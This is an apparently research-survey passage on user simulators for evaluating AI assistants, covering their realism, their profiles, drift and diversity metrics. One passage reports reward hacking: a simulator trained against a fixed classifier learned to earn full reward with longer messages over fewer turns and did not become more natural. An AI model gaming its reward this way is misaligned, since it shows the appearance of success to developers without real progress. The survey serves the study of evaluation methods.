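Naous and colleagues tested how UserLM-8b affects an assistant's score by having it bring 65 small maths and programming tasks to GPT-4o. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of them when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They attribute the drop to UserLM-8b's realism. In their view, real users phrase things indirectly and reveal them at their own pace, assistants handle this badly, and earlier simulators had hidden the weakness.

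This is plausible, but the results for maths and programming suggest that much of the fall has another cause. On programming tasks, the two simulators conveyed about the same share of the necessary information (79% for GPT-4o and 77% for UserLM-8b), and the success rate fell only from 70% to 63%. On maths problems, GPT-4o conveyed 97% of the necessary information and UserLM-8b 77%, and the success rate fell from 85% to 46%. The averages imply that about three in ten tasks were maths problems, so maths accounts for roughly 12 points of the 17-point overall fall.

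Every piece of information in these maths problems was needed to solve them. If the simulated user never mentions that the train leaves at nine, no assistant can work out when it arrives. Real users forget things too, but one who wanted the answer would probably give the departure time eventually, especially if asked.

The team's settings may also have contributed. The raw output wasn't good enough for the experiment, so they discarded messages of more than 25 words, prevented the model from ending the conversation and blocked a few common first words. UserLM-8b also added requirements of its own in 44% of conversations, such as a particular name for a function. No people attempted the 65 tasks, so nobody knows whether 57.4% is closer to the human figure than 74.6%.

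Gul and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind UserLM-8b, now warn that a simulator that leaves out requirements can make an assistant appear to fail. Their successor to UserLM-8b, UserLM-2.0, starts from a fine-tuned simulator and adds reinforcement learning. The training rewards it for conveying the whole task, stopping at the right time and writing messages that a classifier labels as human. The classifier needs retraining every 25 steps because, against a fixed one, the simulator soon learned to earn the full reward by writing longer messages over fewer turns, without becoming more natural.

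Gul and colleagues count a conversation as valid if it conveys at least 80% of the task, ends properly, avoids basic errors such as copying the instructions, and passes at least one of three detectors. By this standard, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 13.0% for UserLM-8b, 6.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 80.2% for real conversations. UserLM-2.0's rate fell to 12.6% on tasks with seven pieces of information. A team that discards invalid conversations will therefore end up with mostly easy tasks, unless it keeps generating until every task has enough valid ones.

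Passing one detector out of three is a lenient test. The strictest detector, which the team trained separately for each simulator, gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average 9% probability of being human, compared with 25% before reinforcement learning and 96% for real conversations. Reinforcement learning made the simulator much better at its task but also easier for a specialized detector to identify.

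### Training a simulator on synthetic users

Real conversations are hard to obtain, so a simulator may instead be trained on messages that another model wrote. The Stanford group behind HumanLM, a simulator of how people respond to posts, articles and chatbots, spent about a month trying this. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe training one model on 10,000 synthetic responses and another on about 10,000 real ones, with the same computing power. They trained both with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to one prompt and training favours those that score above their average. The score measured how similar the model's response was to the one in the data. During training, it rose steadily on the synthetic responses but barely changed on the real ones.

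To find out why, they used Qwen3-8B, which hadn't been trained on either dataset, to measure how probable each kind of response was. Responses from GPT-4o-mini were about as probable as Qwen's own, even though different companies made the two models. Real responses were less probable, and their probabilities varied much more. Wu and Khatua link this to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that neural networks trained on different data converge on similar representations of the world. If so, a simulator trained on synthetic responses only has to learn to write like a language model, which it nearly does already.

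One of their examples is a Reddit post about whether politics and social media are ruining people's lives. A carefully prompted model takes a side but gives much the same reasons over many attempts. Some real commenters mocked the post, while others objected that ignoring politics is a privilege or blamed the way downvotes decide what people see.

The flat score on real responses doesn't prove that the model learned nothing from them. A person might respond to a post like that in many ways, and the score compares the model's attempt with the one response somebody gave, so even a perfect simulator would often miss. Similarly, *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same user might not repeat their response. The comparison also tracked each model on its own kind of data, so it didn't directly test whether synthetic training carries over to real users, though it's reasonable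 to infer that it doesn't. Wu and Khatua leave open whether more varied prompts, or a few real responses as a starting point, would produce better synthetic data.

For anyone developing a simulator, the practical lesson is that progress on synthetic conversations says almost nothing about progress towards real users.

HumanLM is trained on real responses and rewarded for matching the user's stance, emotion and other states, as well as the response as a whole. Wu, Choi and colleagues tested it on chats adapted from WildChat, where a language model judged how well each simulator's message matched the substance of what the real user wrote next. HumanLM scored about 6%. UserLM-8b scored 2.5%, lower than an assistant model with only a prompt. So a simulator can write much like users in general and still be poor at predicting what a particular user will say. Most evaluations need only the general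 resemblance, but a study of how individuals change their minds would also need the simulator to predict what particular users say.

### Profiles, and how they go wrong

Simulated users also need to differ from one another. Researchers usually try to achieve this by adding profiles, which are descriptions of a user's traits, knowledge or style, to the simulator's instructions. They often invent these profiles (e.g. "you are an angry customer").

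*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests simulated users with and without such directions. Without them, GPT-4o re-enacted 600 WildChat conversations from only a description of the task, and a language-model judge compared each simulated user with the original. The two matched in only 6–8% of cases on demeanour, style, pacing and how the user shared information. For example, where the real user had written "can u list three things that the government does", the simulator wrote "Hi there! I'm looking to understand more about the roles of government".

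Hand-written directions caused a different problem by making simulated users exaggerate. Some tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, instruct the simulated customer to be "extremely distraught". Llama 3 responded with stage directions such as "\*sobbing\*", while GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now." GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with the benchmark's directions and 514 without them. When Zhu and colleagues removed the directions from the retail tasks, the tested agent's average success rate across six simulators rose from 61.4% to 68.4%, and its success rate with GPT-4o as the customer rose from 60.5% to 77.2%. Two teams that run the same benchmark with different simulators are therefore testing their agents at different levels of difficulty.

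Zhu and colleagues replaced the invented characters with profiles of real users. They selected 21,637 English conversations with GPT-4o from WildChat, each with at least three substantive turns. These came from 7,311 users and yielded 7,275 profiles. Each profile has up to 15 commands with examples from the user's messages. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, and one of its examples is "hmm i think the older people". The examples show the simulator how far to take each command, which keeps it from caricaturing the user. The profile also gives details such as the user's age and education, where the user mentioned them or a model could guess them.

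With these profiles, the overall match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. Both figures include technical knowledge, which matched about 93% of the time with or without a profile. On the other four aspects, the average rose from about 7% to 33%, so two-thirds of the comparisons still failed. Spelling, phrasing and formality improved least, to 26%. Two conversations by the same person wouldn't always match either, so the ideal is somewhat below 100%. GPT-4o wrote the profiles, played the users and judged the results, so a check by human judges would be useful.

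On τ-bench, adding a randomly chosen profile lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. The effect ranged from a gain of 7.3 points to a loss of 15.5. Both extremes came from gpt-oss-20b, a simulator that ignored the message containing the profile, so much of the variation must come from something other than the users' style.

In one failed task, a simulated customer with a terse style asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four instead of two. The simulator had followed the style so closely that it left out a detail the task depended on. A real customer who wanted to keep two flights might well have mentioned them, even if they usually wrote tersely.

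The profiles are based on WildChat's users, who are mostly young and well educated. Two-thirds of them contributed only one conversation, so a profile may not reflect how someone usually writes. The guesses about users' circumstances are unreliable. When checked against what users had said about themselves, the guessed age group was right in 30 of 54 cases. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) presents a method intended to simulate users beyond those in the log. It converts conversations into points in a learned space, then turns points from that space, including new ones, into instructions for the simulator.

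A profile can also distort parts of the conversation that it doesn't mention, such as its length. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) reports that real WildChat conversations in its test averaged 4.3 turns, while those from simulators prompted with a persona and goal averaged 7.9. Simulators given a written scenario averaged 8.6 turns, and adding a limit on length reduced this to 4.5.

### Profiles based on social identity

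Many profiles contain little more than an age, a gender and an ethnicity. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) gave four models from 2023 such profiles, covering 16 identities, and compared their answers with those of 3,200 participants. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. On questions about what it is like to have a given identity, the models' answers for people with impaired vision were closer to the imitations than to those people's own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. For example, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border when it was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision.

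The three researchers attribute this to the training text. People seldom state their identity when they write about something else, so a phrase like "a person with impaired vision" appears mostly in text *about* such people, often written by others. They found that replacing a group's label with names associated with the group often brought the answers of simulated Black men and women closer to what members of the group had written, though differences remained.

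They also found that the models' answers for a group varied less than those of the group's members. They attribute this to training that rewards the most likely text. Kang and colleagues instead attribute the narrowing to assistant training. They argue that learning to predict text rewards a model for giving each continuation its true probability, so a base model that samples from these probabilities should reproduce the variety. Their matched pairs support this explanation for variety of wording, but they didn't compare social groups.

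The four models are old, but the problem persists. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real users varied more from one conversation to the next than simulated ones did. Some topics, such as abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, came up only among the real users, because models with safety training avoid raising them. A researcher testing how an assistant handles political questions would get hardly any from such a simulator without writing them into the task.

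### When the simulated person changes with the experiment

Even an accurate profile, such as "a 30-year-old man", can fit millions of people. The model simulating the user has to fill in the rest from the conversation, including the tested system's replies. Lin, Yun and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* (ICML 2026) that this undermines comparisons between systems.

Lin and colleagues imagine two health coaches, both AI agents, that talk to the same simulated 30-year-old man. One discusses his training in technical terms, and the other talks about physical activity in general. The model simulating him may continue the first conversation as a serious athlete would and the second as a less active man would. If the second man is more satisfied, his coach may be better, or he may be easier to please. Lin and colleagues call this change in the simulated person "user drift."

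In an experiment with people, chance decides who meets which coach, and meeting one doesn't alter anyone's past. A language model has learned from records of ordinary life, where people choose for themselves and technical talk about training mostly involves athletes. When such talk appears in a conversation, the model treats it as evidence about who the user is. In symbols, let *L* be the profile, *x* the traits it leaves out, *a* the version of the system, and *S*(*a*, *x*) the average satisfaction of users with those traits. Then

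average with people = Σ P(*x* | *L*) × *S*(*a*, *x*)

average in simulation = Σ P(*x* | *a*, *L*) × *S*(*a*, *x*)

The only difference is the *a* in the second probability, which lets the mix of users depend on the system they meet.

Suppose the kettle shop compares two versions of its returns assistant. Version A quotes the terms of the guarantee, and version B is chatty. Half of the shop's customers are easygoing and half are demanding. Easygoing customers are satisfied 80% of the time and demanding ones 40%, whichever version they get, so both versions would score 60% with real customers. But legal language makes the simulator more likely to continue as a demanding customer, so 70% of version A's simulated customers are demanding, compared with 30% of version B's. Version A then scores 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%, and version B scores 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%. The shop would see version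 B lead by 16 points, even though the two versions satisfy real customers equally often.

To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about something that the system couldn't have changed, which statisticians call a negative control outcome. The shop could ask whether the customer had ever made a formal complaint before this purchase. If 60% of demanding customers and 20% of easygoing ones say yes, the answer is yes for 48% of version A's customers and 32% of version B's. The total variation distance between the two sets of answers is

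½ × (|0.48 − 0.32| + |0.52 − 0.68|) = 0.16

With randomly assigned people, the distance would be zero apart from chance. Because chance alone keeps the measured distance above zero, it makes sense to run one version twice and measure the distance between those two batches. The researcher should ask the question in a separate copy of the conversation, so that it can't influence the answer about satisfaction.

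There may be drift even when the distance is small. In the example, the share of demanding customers differs by 40 points between the versions, but answers to the question about complaints differ by only 16 because they are an imperfect sign of being demanding. A question unrelated to being demanding, such as one about eye colour, would show no difference.

Lin and colleagues ran the test on simulated opinion surveys and on conversations in which an agent praised or criticized a book or film. Before any correction, they found substantial drift in most models, although two of the smallest and oldest showed very little in the film conversations. To correct the drift, they ask the simulated users about traits missing from the profile, add randomly chosen answers from both versions' conversations to the profile, and rerun the simulation so that both versions are tested on a user with the same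 fixed traits.

The choice of added traits mattered a good deal. In the surveys, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the drift worse for several models. Questions about the subject of the experiment reduced it, though hardly at all for GPT-OSS-20B in the book and film conversations. So the kettle shop would do better to specify how patient its customers are and how they feel about guarantees than where they live. But it shouldn't specify everything, because each added trait risks narrowing the range of customers, and a comparison that is fair for a few kinds of customer may not hold for the rest.

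## Comparing simulated messages with human messages

Before using a simulator to measure anything, a team can check whether the simulator's messages resemble those of real users. The team gives people and the simulator the same tasks, then compares single messages, whole conversations, and how much the users differ from one another. It needs all three comparisons because a simulator can do well on one and badly on another. In the kettle shop, each simulated message might look plausible, but the customer might never object to anything in the whole conversation. Even if each conversation looks plausible, a thousand simulated customers might all be equally patient.

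### Giving people and simulators the same tasks

If simulated and human users bring different tasks, comparing their messages partly measures a difference in topic. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, took tasks from about 1,000 real conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-1M, another public collection. In each conversation, a user spent at least four turns on one task. The tasks covered 16 domains, from cybersecurity to songwriting, and a model summarised each one in a phrase such as "create a resume for an accounts assistant position". Seven simulators then brought the same tasks to GPT-4o-mini. One was UserLM-8b, the simulator fine-tuned on WildChat's user messages. The other six came from prompting GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 in two ways, as "a human user" and with a persona written for the task.

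Even this matching is incomplete, because the real users had talked to other assistants, and people respond to what they read. Wang and colleagues' comparison of planning tasks has the same weakness. Their participants used models from four companies, while their simulated users talked only to GPT models. The assistants wrote 1,308 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn to people and 496 to simulators. Some of the apparent differences between real and simulated users may therefore come from the assistants.

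The experimenters' settings can also create or hide a difference. Liu and colleagues didn't let simulators end a conversation before the fourth turn and stopped every conversation after the tenth. People and GPT-4o-mini with the generic prompt both averaged 7.0 turns, but because of those limits the match is weak evidence of similarity. UserLM-8b wrote 90 words per conversation, compared with 150 for people, but the team had followed the model developers' advice to discard any message of more than 25 words.

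### Comparing single messages

Researchers can compare single messages by giving the simulator a real conversation up to some point and checking its next message against the one the user sent. Both messages then follow the same assistant behaviour.

*Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) was an early, large-scale comparison of simulated and human messages. The researchers gave nine open-weight models the user's first message and the chatbot's reply from 2,000 English WildChat conversations, and had them write the user's next message using 46 different prompts. They then checked whether 21 measures, such as length, politeness and sentiment, correlated between the simulated and real messages. Agreement was fairly low, and the choice of prompt affected it more than the choice of model. The models did better when the user's first message resembled a model's writing, with polite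 phrasing and few typos.

The study tested models that are now old, but it included a control that later work often lacks. Twelve people who had written none of the conversations attempted the same task and produced 1,273 messages. They matched the real users' syntax better than the models did, but did no better on vocabulary, meaning or style. This supports the earlier point that even a good simulator will often miss the exact message a user sent. The models were clearly worse than the people at judging when to stop. They continued the conversation 87–99% of the time and predicted its end less well than random guessing, while the people predicted it better than chance.

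Comparing the two sets of messages as wholes avoids having to guess a particular reply. The simplest measures concern vocabulary, such as the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. The kettle customer's "dont have it on me, was like last tuesday? its the lid" has 12 words, all different, so its ratio is 1. The simulator's opening message has 21 words, and "a" occurs three times, so its ratio is 19/21, or about 0.90. The simulator's ratio is lower because its message is longer and longer texts have to reuse words, not because its vocabulary is poorer.

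N-gram diversity is the same ratio for sequences of *n* words. The simulator's opening message contains 20 two-word sequences, all different, so its two-word diversity is 1. The measure is more useful for many messages together because repeated stock phrases lower the ratio. If a thousand simulated customers all end with "Thank you so much for your help!", each two-word sequence in that sentence adds one to the number of different sequences and a thousand to the total.

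Studies disagree about whether simulators use a more or less varied vocabulary than people. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, built simulated users for Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Real users had an average type-token ratio of 0.50 per session, while GPT-4o had 0.41 and GPT-5.2 had 0.27, which makes the models look repetitive. But the team also calculated the entropy of each session's words,

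*H* = −Σ *p*(*w*) log *p*(*w*)

where *p*(*w*) is the share of the session's words that are the word *w*. Entropy is high when a speaker spreads their usage over many words. It was 6.5 for people and 7.7 for GPT-5.2, so by this measure the model was more varied. Differences in length probably explain much of the contradiction. A longer session repeats more words, which lowers the ratio, but it also introduces more different words, which raises the entropy.

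Liu and colleagues used a measure that is less sensitive to text length: the average number of words before a text's type-token ratio falls to a set level. Real users scored 59, GPT-4o-mini 112 and GPT-5.2 153 (with the generic prompt), so the prompted assistants used a much more varied vocabulary than real users. UserLM-8b scored only 21. Fine-tuning may cause such low scores by teaching a model to use the most common phrases in place of rare ones. When Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues increased their training data from 40,000 to 160,000 sessions, their simulator's type-token ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.38.

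A higher diversity score is therefore not always better. The goal is to match the score of human messages, measured on texts of the same length. To measure how closely a user's pronouns, articles and other function words match the chatbot's, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues repeatedly drew 200 words from each speaker and averaged the results. A team could use the same method to equalise text length when calculating type-token ratios.

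### Comparing what the messages do

Researchers label each message with its dialogue acts, meaning what the writer is doing, such as asking, answering, correcting or thanking. They then compare how often each act occurs in simulated and human messages. This can show that a simulated customer never complains, which vocabulary measures can't detect.

Liu and colleagues labelled what the user wants and how the user reacts to the last reply. For these reactions, the total variation distance from real users was 0.45 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.28 for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for UserLM-8b, and the prompted simulators gave far more praise. Requests also differed. Real users applying for jobs mostly asked the assistant to write or revise a document, while GPT-4o-mini more often generated requests for advice on how to improve one. An evaluation that used GPT-4o-mini to simulate these users would therefore test career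 advice, although most of them want a finished CV.

UserLM-8b had an advantage, since some of the test conversations came from the collection on which its developers trained it. A language model assigned the labels, and the team checked it on 90 conversations that they had labelled by hand. It found 88% of the users' intents, and 77% of the intents it assigned were correct. Complaints and other kinds of feedback that an over-friendly simulator leaves out were too rare to check well.

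Liu and colleagues also compared what simulated and real users revealed about themselves, such as their age, illnesses or family, and found a larger difference when the simulator had a persona. GPT-5.2's distance from people rose from 0.58 with the generic prompt to 0.92 with a persona written for the task, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.50 to 0.78. A simulator given the description "a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes" tends to mention the diagnosis to the assistant, whereas many real users just ask their question.

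The table lists some of the largest simulator artifacts, which are features that recur in simulated messages but are rarer or absent in human ones. The figures from Liu and colleagues are for the generic prompt.

| Feature of the user's side | People | Simulated users | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per message | 37 | 178 | Wang and colleagues |
| Conversations with only positive feedback | 25% | 99.6% | Wang and colleagues |
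| Conversations in which the user promises to follow the advice | 14% | 96% | Wang and colleagues |
| Conversations in a polite tone | 5% | 99.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| Conversations in formal language | 50% | 78% | Wang and colleagues |
| User's words per conversation | 150 | 418 (GPT-4o-mini), 659 (GPT-5.2) | Liu and colleagues |
| Error rate from a grammar checker | 9.2 | 2.1 (GPT-4o-mini), 9.9 (GPT-5.2) | Liu and colleagues |

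The promises are probably the oddest of these. Simulated users often ended with a line like "Thanks, I'll follow your plan". Most human users took the advice and left, and 72% of them gave no feedback.

The size of an artifact depends on the model, the prompt and how researchers count it. In the customer-service study described earlier, only 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite. A list of artifacts can also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.2, for example, made about as many grammar errors as people did. A team should therefore measure the artifacts in its own simulator rather than rely on a list made with another one.

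### What a classifier test proves

Each of these measures tests for a difference that someone chose in advance. In the two-sample classifier test, a classifier learns the differences from the data. Researchers train it on part of an equal mix of human and simulated conversations and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the two sets are indistinguishable, the accuracy should be about 50%.

The accuracy also gives a minimum for the total variation distance. As before, let P be the distribution of conversations with people and Q the distribution with the simulator. Let *A* be the set of conversations that the classifier labels as simulated. With equal numbers of each kind, its accuracy *a* is the average of its success on simulated conversations and its success on human ones:

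*a* = ½ Q(*A*) + ½ (1 − P(*A*)) = ½ + ½ (Q(*A*) − P(*A*))

Since the total variation distance is the largest such difference for any event, Q(*A*) − P(*A*) can't exceed it. Therefore

TV(P, Q) ≥ 2*a* − 1

An accuracy of 90% implies a distance of at least 0.8, but this minimum is an estimate because the test uses a finite sample. With 400 test conversations, the accuracy has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the minimum lies somewhere between 0.74 and 0.86.

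A large distance doesn't mean a score is wrong. If real kettle customers always made typos and simulated ones never did, a classifier could tell them apart with 100% accuracy, but a returns assistant that coped with typos could succeed equally often with both groups.

A low accuracy proves even less. At 50%, the formula gives a minimum distance of 0, which any actual distance would satisfy, so the result shows only that this classifier failed to tell simulated messages from human ones. For example, a classifier that is given only single messages can't detect that a customer gives the same order number twice.

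*Evaluating Customer Simulators* shows how much a classifier's accuracy depends on what it sees. The paper tests small fine-tuned models on technical support conversations from a telecom company. In the first test, the simulator wrote one customer message in a real conversation, and the classifier saw the conversation up to that message. The classifier's accuracy was 64% for the best simulator, a version of Gemma, and 93% for a prompted GPT-4o-mini. In the second test, the models wrote whole conversations, and accuracy was at least 97.7% for every simulator, including 98.6% for the same version of Gemma.

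This increase is not surprising. An accuracy of 64% implies a distance of at least 0.27 per message. Each conversation had about ten customer messages, and by the formula given earlier, a distance of 0.27 per message can produce a distance of up to 0.96 over ten messages. In the whole conversations, the fine-tuned models also wrote the support agent's messages, so the classifier could use the agent's mistakes as well as the customer's.

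Human judges, however, could barely tell the best simulator from real customers. Sixteen volunteers compared pairs of conversations and chose the more realistic one. The fine-tuned Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, ranked just behind the real conversations, which came out ahead in only 59% of resamples of the votes. But the classifier recognised Qwen's conversations with 97.7% accuracy. Either it found real differences that people miss when they read one conversation at a time, or it relied on something trivial.

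One way to find out which differences a classifier relies on is to remove a suspected difference and train the classifier again. The study used a model to translate all the conversations into polite English, which should remove most typos, abbreviations and rudeness. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases still reached 96% on Qwen's conversations, down from 97.5%. Typos and tone therefore explain very little of the difference, and the rest is presumably in which topics the speakers discuss and in what order. A team could then test whether the remaining difference matters by changing it in the simulated messages and checking whether the tested system's score changes.

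A language model is a poor substitute for either kind of judge. When GPT-4o-mini rated customers for coherence, it gave the ones it had simulated itself 4.98 out of 5 and real customers 4.52, even though the volunteers had ranked its conversations as the least realistic of all.

A team can also use the classifier to improve the simulator, as Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues did. After fine-tuning their simulator on real sessions, they trained a classifier to recognise its conversations. In each simulated conversation they found the two messages that most revealed it as simulated, generated eight alternatives for each, and trained the simulator to prefer the one that looked most human. They repeated this three times, with a new classifier each time.

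When team members saw a real and a simulated session side by side, they picked the real one 67% of the time before this training and 55% after it. With 100 pairs per simulator, 55% is indistinguishable from guessing. The classifiers still did better on longer conversations. For the second-round simulator, their accuracy was 54% at the first turn, 67% at the fifth and 76% at the tenth. A simulator that is good enough for short conversations may therefore be inadequate for an evaluation with long ones.

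### Measuring the spread across users

A simulator may produce convincing conversations but leave out whole groups of users. MAUVE, introduced earlier as a measure of similarity between two collections of text, can detect some such gaps. An embedding model first turns every message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar content get similar lists. A program then sorts the messages into clusters, of which Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues used 250. Let P and Q now be the shares of human and simulated messages in each cluster. For a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, the program calculates two divergences:

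KL(P‖R) = Σ P log(P/R) and KL(Q‖R) = Σ Q log(Q/R)

The first value is large if people often send kinds of message that the simulator rarely sends, and the second is large if the simulator often sends kinds that people rarely send. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the two values (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1) trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. On Ash's users, GPT-4o scored 0.13 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.02. The fine-tuned simulator scored 0.94, and two rounds of training against classifiers raised this to 0.98.

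MAUVE pools all the messages, so its score doesn't show whether a few users sent all the angry ones or every user sent one. It therefore helps to compare groups as well. Liu and colleagues calculated how much users wrote in each of 16 domains and correlated the human figures with the simulated ones. People wrote much more in some domains than in others. For GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 with the generic prompt, the correlation was about zero, so these simulators' messages were too long and their length didn't vary across domains as it did for people. The correlation for UserLM-8b was 0.42, but the model didn't reproduce other variation, such as the greater sadness that people expressed when writing songs and poems.

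*Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* (Stolte and Fetzer, 2026) provides the best evidence that synthetic conversations can be as varied as human ones. Stolte and Fetzer generated German consultations in which a clinician takes a patient's history about sexually transmitted infections. A program sampled a fictional medical record, two personas, a conversation style, a setting and an order of topics, and then a language model wrote the dialogue. An earlier set of 51 dialogues lacked most of these sources of variation.

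To measure variety, they turned each dialogue into a point by averaging the embeddings of its sentences, then calculated the participation ratio of the resulting cloud of points:

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is now the variance along the cloud's *i*-th principal direction. If all the variation lies along one direction, the ratio is 1. If it is spread evenly over ten, the ratio is 10. For samples of 51 dialogues, the early set scored 9.2 and the varied set 23.3. A collection of real exchanges between doctors and patients scored 24.3, and one of mock consultations between clinicians and trained role-players scored 18.3.

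This is good evidence that the generation method matters a great deal, but weaker evidence that the variety resembles that of human messages. Stolte and Fetzer themselves found that length could reverse the ranking. With 401 dialogues at full length, the real exchanges scored 53.0 and the synthetic ones 41.5, but the real exchanges had only about 8 sentences each and the synthetic ones 71. When they cut the synthetic dialogues to 8 sentences, the synthetic score rose to 59.3, above that of the real exchanges.

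Length has an even stronger effect on how far the points lie from the centre of their cloud. Averages over fewer sentences vary more, and their typical distance from the centre is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sentences. Going from 71 sentences to 8 should therefore multiply the distance by about 3, and in the experiment it increased 2.8 times.

Language and topic could also distort the comparison. The synthetic dialogues were in German and the human ones in English, and an embedding model may spread texts in one language more widely than texts in the other. The human collections covered many medical subjects, while the synthetic dialogues covered only one, which should have made them less varied. These effects may partly cancel out, to an unknown degree.

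Even a fair comparison of participation ratios would not show whether two collections vary in the same directions, because the ratio only counts the directions. A synthetic collection could vary in setting and dialect while the human one varied in mood and patience. Both could then score 23, even if a classifier separated them perfectly. The German dialogues also came from a model that wrote both speakers' lines from a plan, so their variety is weak evidence of how varied a simulated user would be when responding to a tested system.

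### Counselling conversations as a detailed case

Counselling is a useful test of simulated users because real transcripts are hard to share, which makes synthetic ones attractive, and because the client's emotions are a large part of the conversation. Two studies compared synthetic counselling sessions with real ones in detail. Both found that the synthetic sessions were similar in structure but different in content, though some of their measurements are less informative than they look.

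*How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025) compared 200 real and 200 synthetic sessions of prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which clients recount the trauma repeatedly. The real sessions had 0.99 speaker changes per turn and the synthetic ones had 0.98. These figures would have matched whatever the clients were like, because the team had merged consecutive turns by the same speaker in the real transcripts, so the speaker had to change at almost every turn.

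Turns averaged 69 words in the real sessions and 23 in the synthetic ones. The standard deviation between sessions was 27 words for the real sessions and under 2 for the synthetic ones. Real clients sometimes talked at length about what had happened to them, which synthetic clients hardly ever did. Vocabulary richness was higher in the synthetic text (0.18 against 0.13), but the real sessions lasted an hour or more, and people reuse words when they talk for that long.

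Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, used a simulated user in the stricter sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played 240 people with profiles from an American health survey and talked to GPT-5.4, which acted as a general-purpose chatbot. A psychotherapist on the team helped write the prompt, which instructed the simulated user to be brief and casual and to keep personal details private by default. The team compared the simulated user's messages with those of clients in HOPE, a collection of real counselling transcripts.

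Simulated and real users revealed about the same number of personal attributes, but often different ones. Out of 21 attributes, such as age, occupation and depression severity, a model found evidence of 9.0 per simulated conversation and 9.1 per real one. Depression severity was evident in 86% of simulated conversations and 27% of real ones, while the user's sex was evident in 25% and 86%. The simulated users talked about their symptoms, while the real clients mentioned facts about their lives in passing. A team that compared only the totals would have concluded that the simulation was accurate.

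Tone followed a similar pattern. The researchers used a dictionary that rates words on how pleasant they are and how much excitement and control they convey. The simulated users' words were less pleasant on average than those of real clients, but average excitement and control did not differ significantly. The largest difference was that real clients' scores changed much more from one message to the next on all three scales, while the simulated users' tone stayed roughly the same throughout.

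Some of that difference may come from length. A message's score is an average over its words, so the scores of short messages vary more. The real clients' turns were shorter, and a turn of one or two words can have an extreme score. The effects were so large that length probably doesn't explain all of the difference, but a fair test would compare messages of equal length.

The simulated users also had a higher type-token ratio, and they hedged more, with phrases such as "I guess" and "not sure", even though the prompt included an instruction not to qualify feelings. But it also included an instruction to stay vague about sensitive subjects, which could have increased the hedging. The clients in HOPE were talking to human counsellors, not typing to a chatbot, so some of these differences might also appear between real people in those two settings.

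### Comparing the problems that users bring out

Such differences matter for an evaluation if they change how the tested system behaves. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues therefore also compared how often the chatbot made mistakes with real and simulated users. They used GPT-5 to flag problems in the chatbot's messages, such as repeating a question or ending a session while the user still wanted to talk. GPT-5 flagged substantially fewer problems when prompted models played the user than when real users did. The prompted models agreed with the chatbot too often and almost never became aggressive. With the fine-tuned simulators, the rate of problems was close to the rate with real users.

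The team then checked whether chatbots that had more problems with real users also had more with simulated ones. Across 14 chatbots, the correlation was 0.53 for the fine-tuned simulator and 0.82 after two rounds of training against classifiers, so training the simulator to look more human seems to have made it more useful as well. Before those two rounds, the fine-tuned simulator already resembled human users much more closely than a prompted Llama model did, with a MAUVE score of 0.94 compared with 0.12. But it showed no visible gain in predicting which chatbots had the most problems, as the Llama model's correlation was 0.63. With only 14 chatbots, the difference between 0.53 and 0.63 could easily be chance.

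In another test, the fine-tuned simulator had to reproduce the result of an experiment with real users. The company had retrained three chatbots to reduce their problems, but this failed.

| Chatbot | Simulated users, before and after | Real users, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Based on Qwen | 2.65% → 3.25% | 2.71% → 3.56% |
| Based on Llama | 2.42% → 2.87% | 2.32% → 2.64% |
| Based on GPT | 1.78% → 2.13% | 1.54% → 1.42% |

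The percentages are the shares of the chatbot's messages that had a problem. The simulated rates are very close to the real ones, and a team that relied on them would have been right not to release the first chatbot. For the third of the three changes, the simulator showed a statistically significant increase, while the rate with real users fell slightly, by an amount that could be chance. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues nevertheless describe the direction of change as consistent for all three.

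GPT-5's flags are also unreliable. A person who reviewed its flags on 100 real sessions agreed with only 45% of them. More than half of the problems counted in the real rates may therefore be false alarms. If GPT-5 makes the same mistakes on simulated conversations, the real and simulated rates can match even where the actual problems differ.

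## Testing whether systems score the same with people

A simulator can resemble people and still give a system the wrong score, so researchers also need to have people and simulators use the same system for the same tasks and compare how often the system succeeds. The two largest comparisons of this kind for AI agents used τ-bench, Sierra's customer-service benchmark.

### How a person takes the simulator's place

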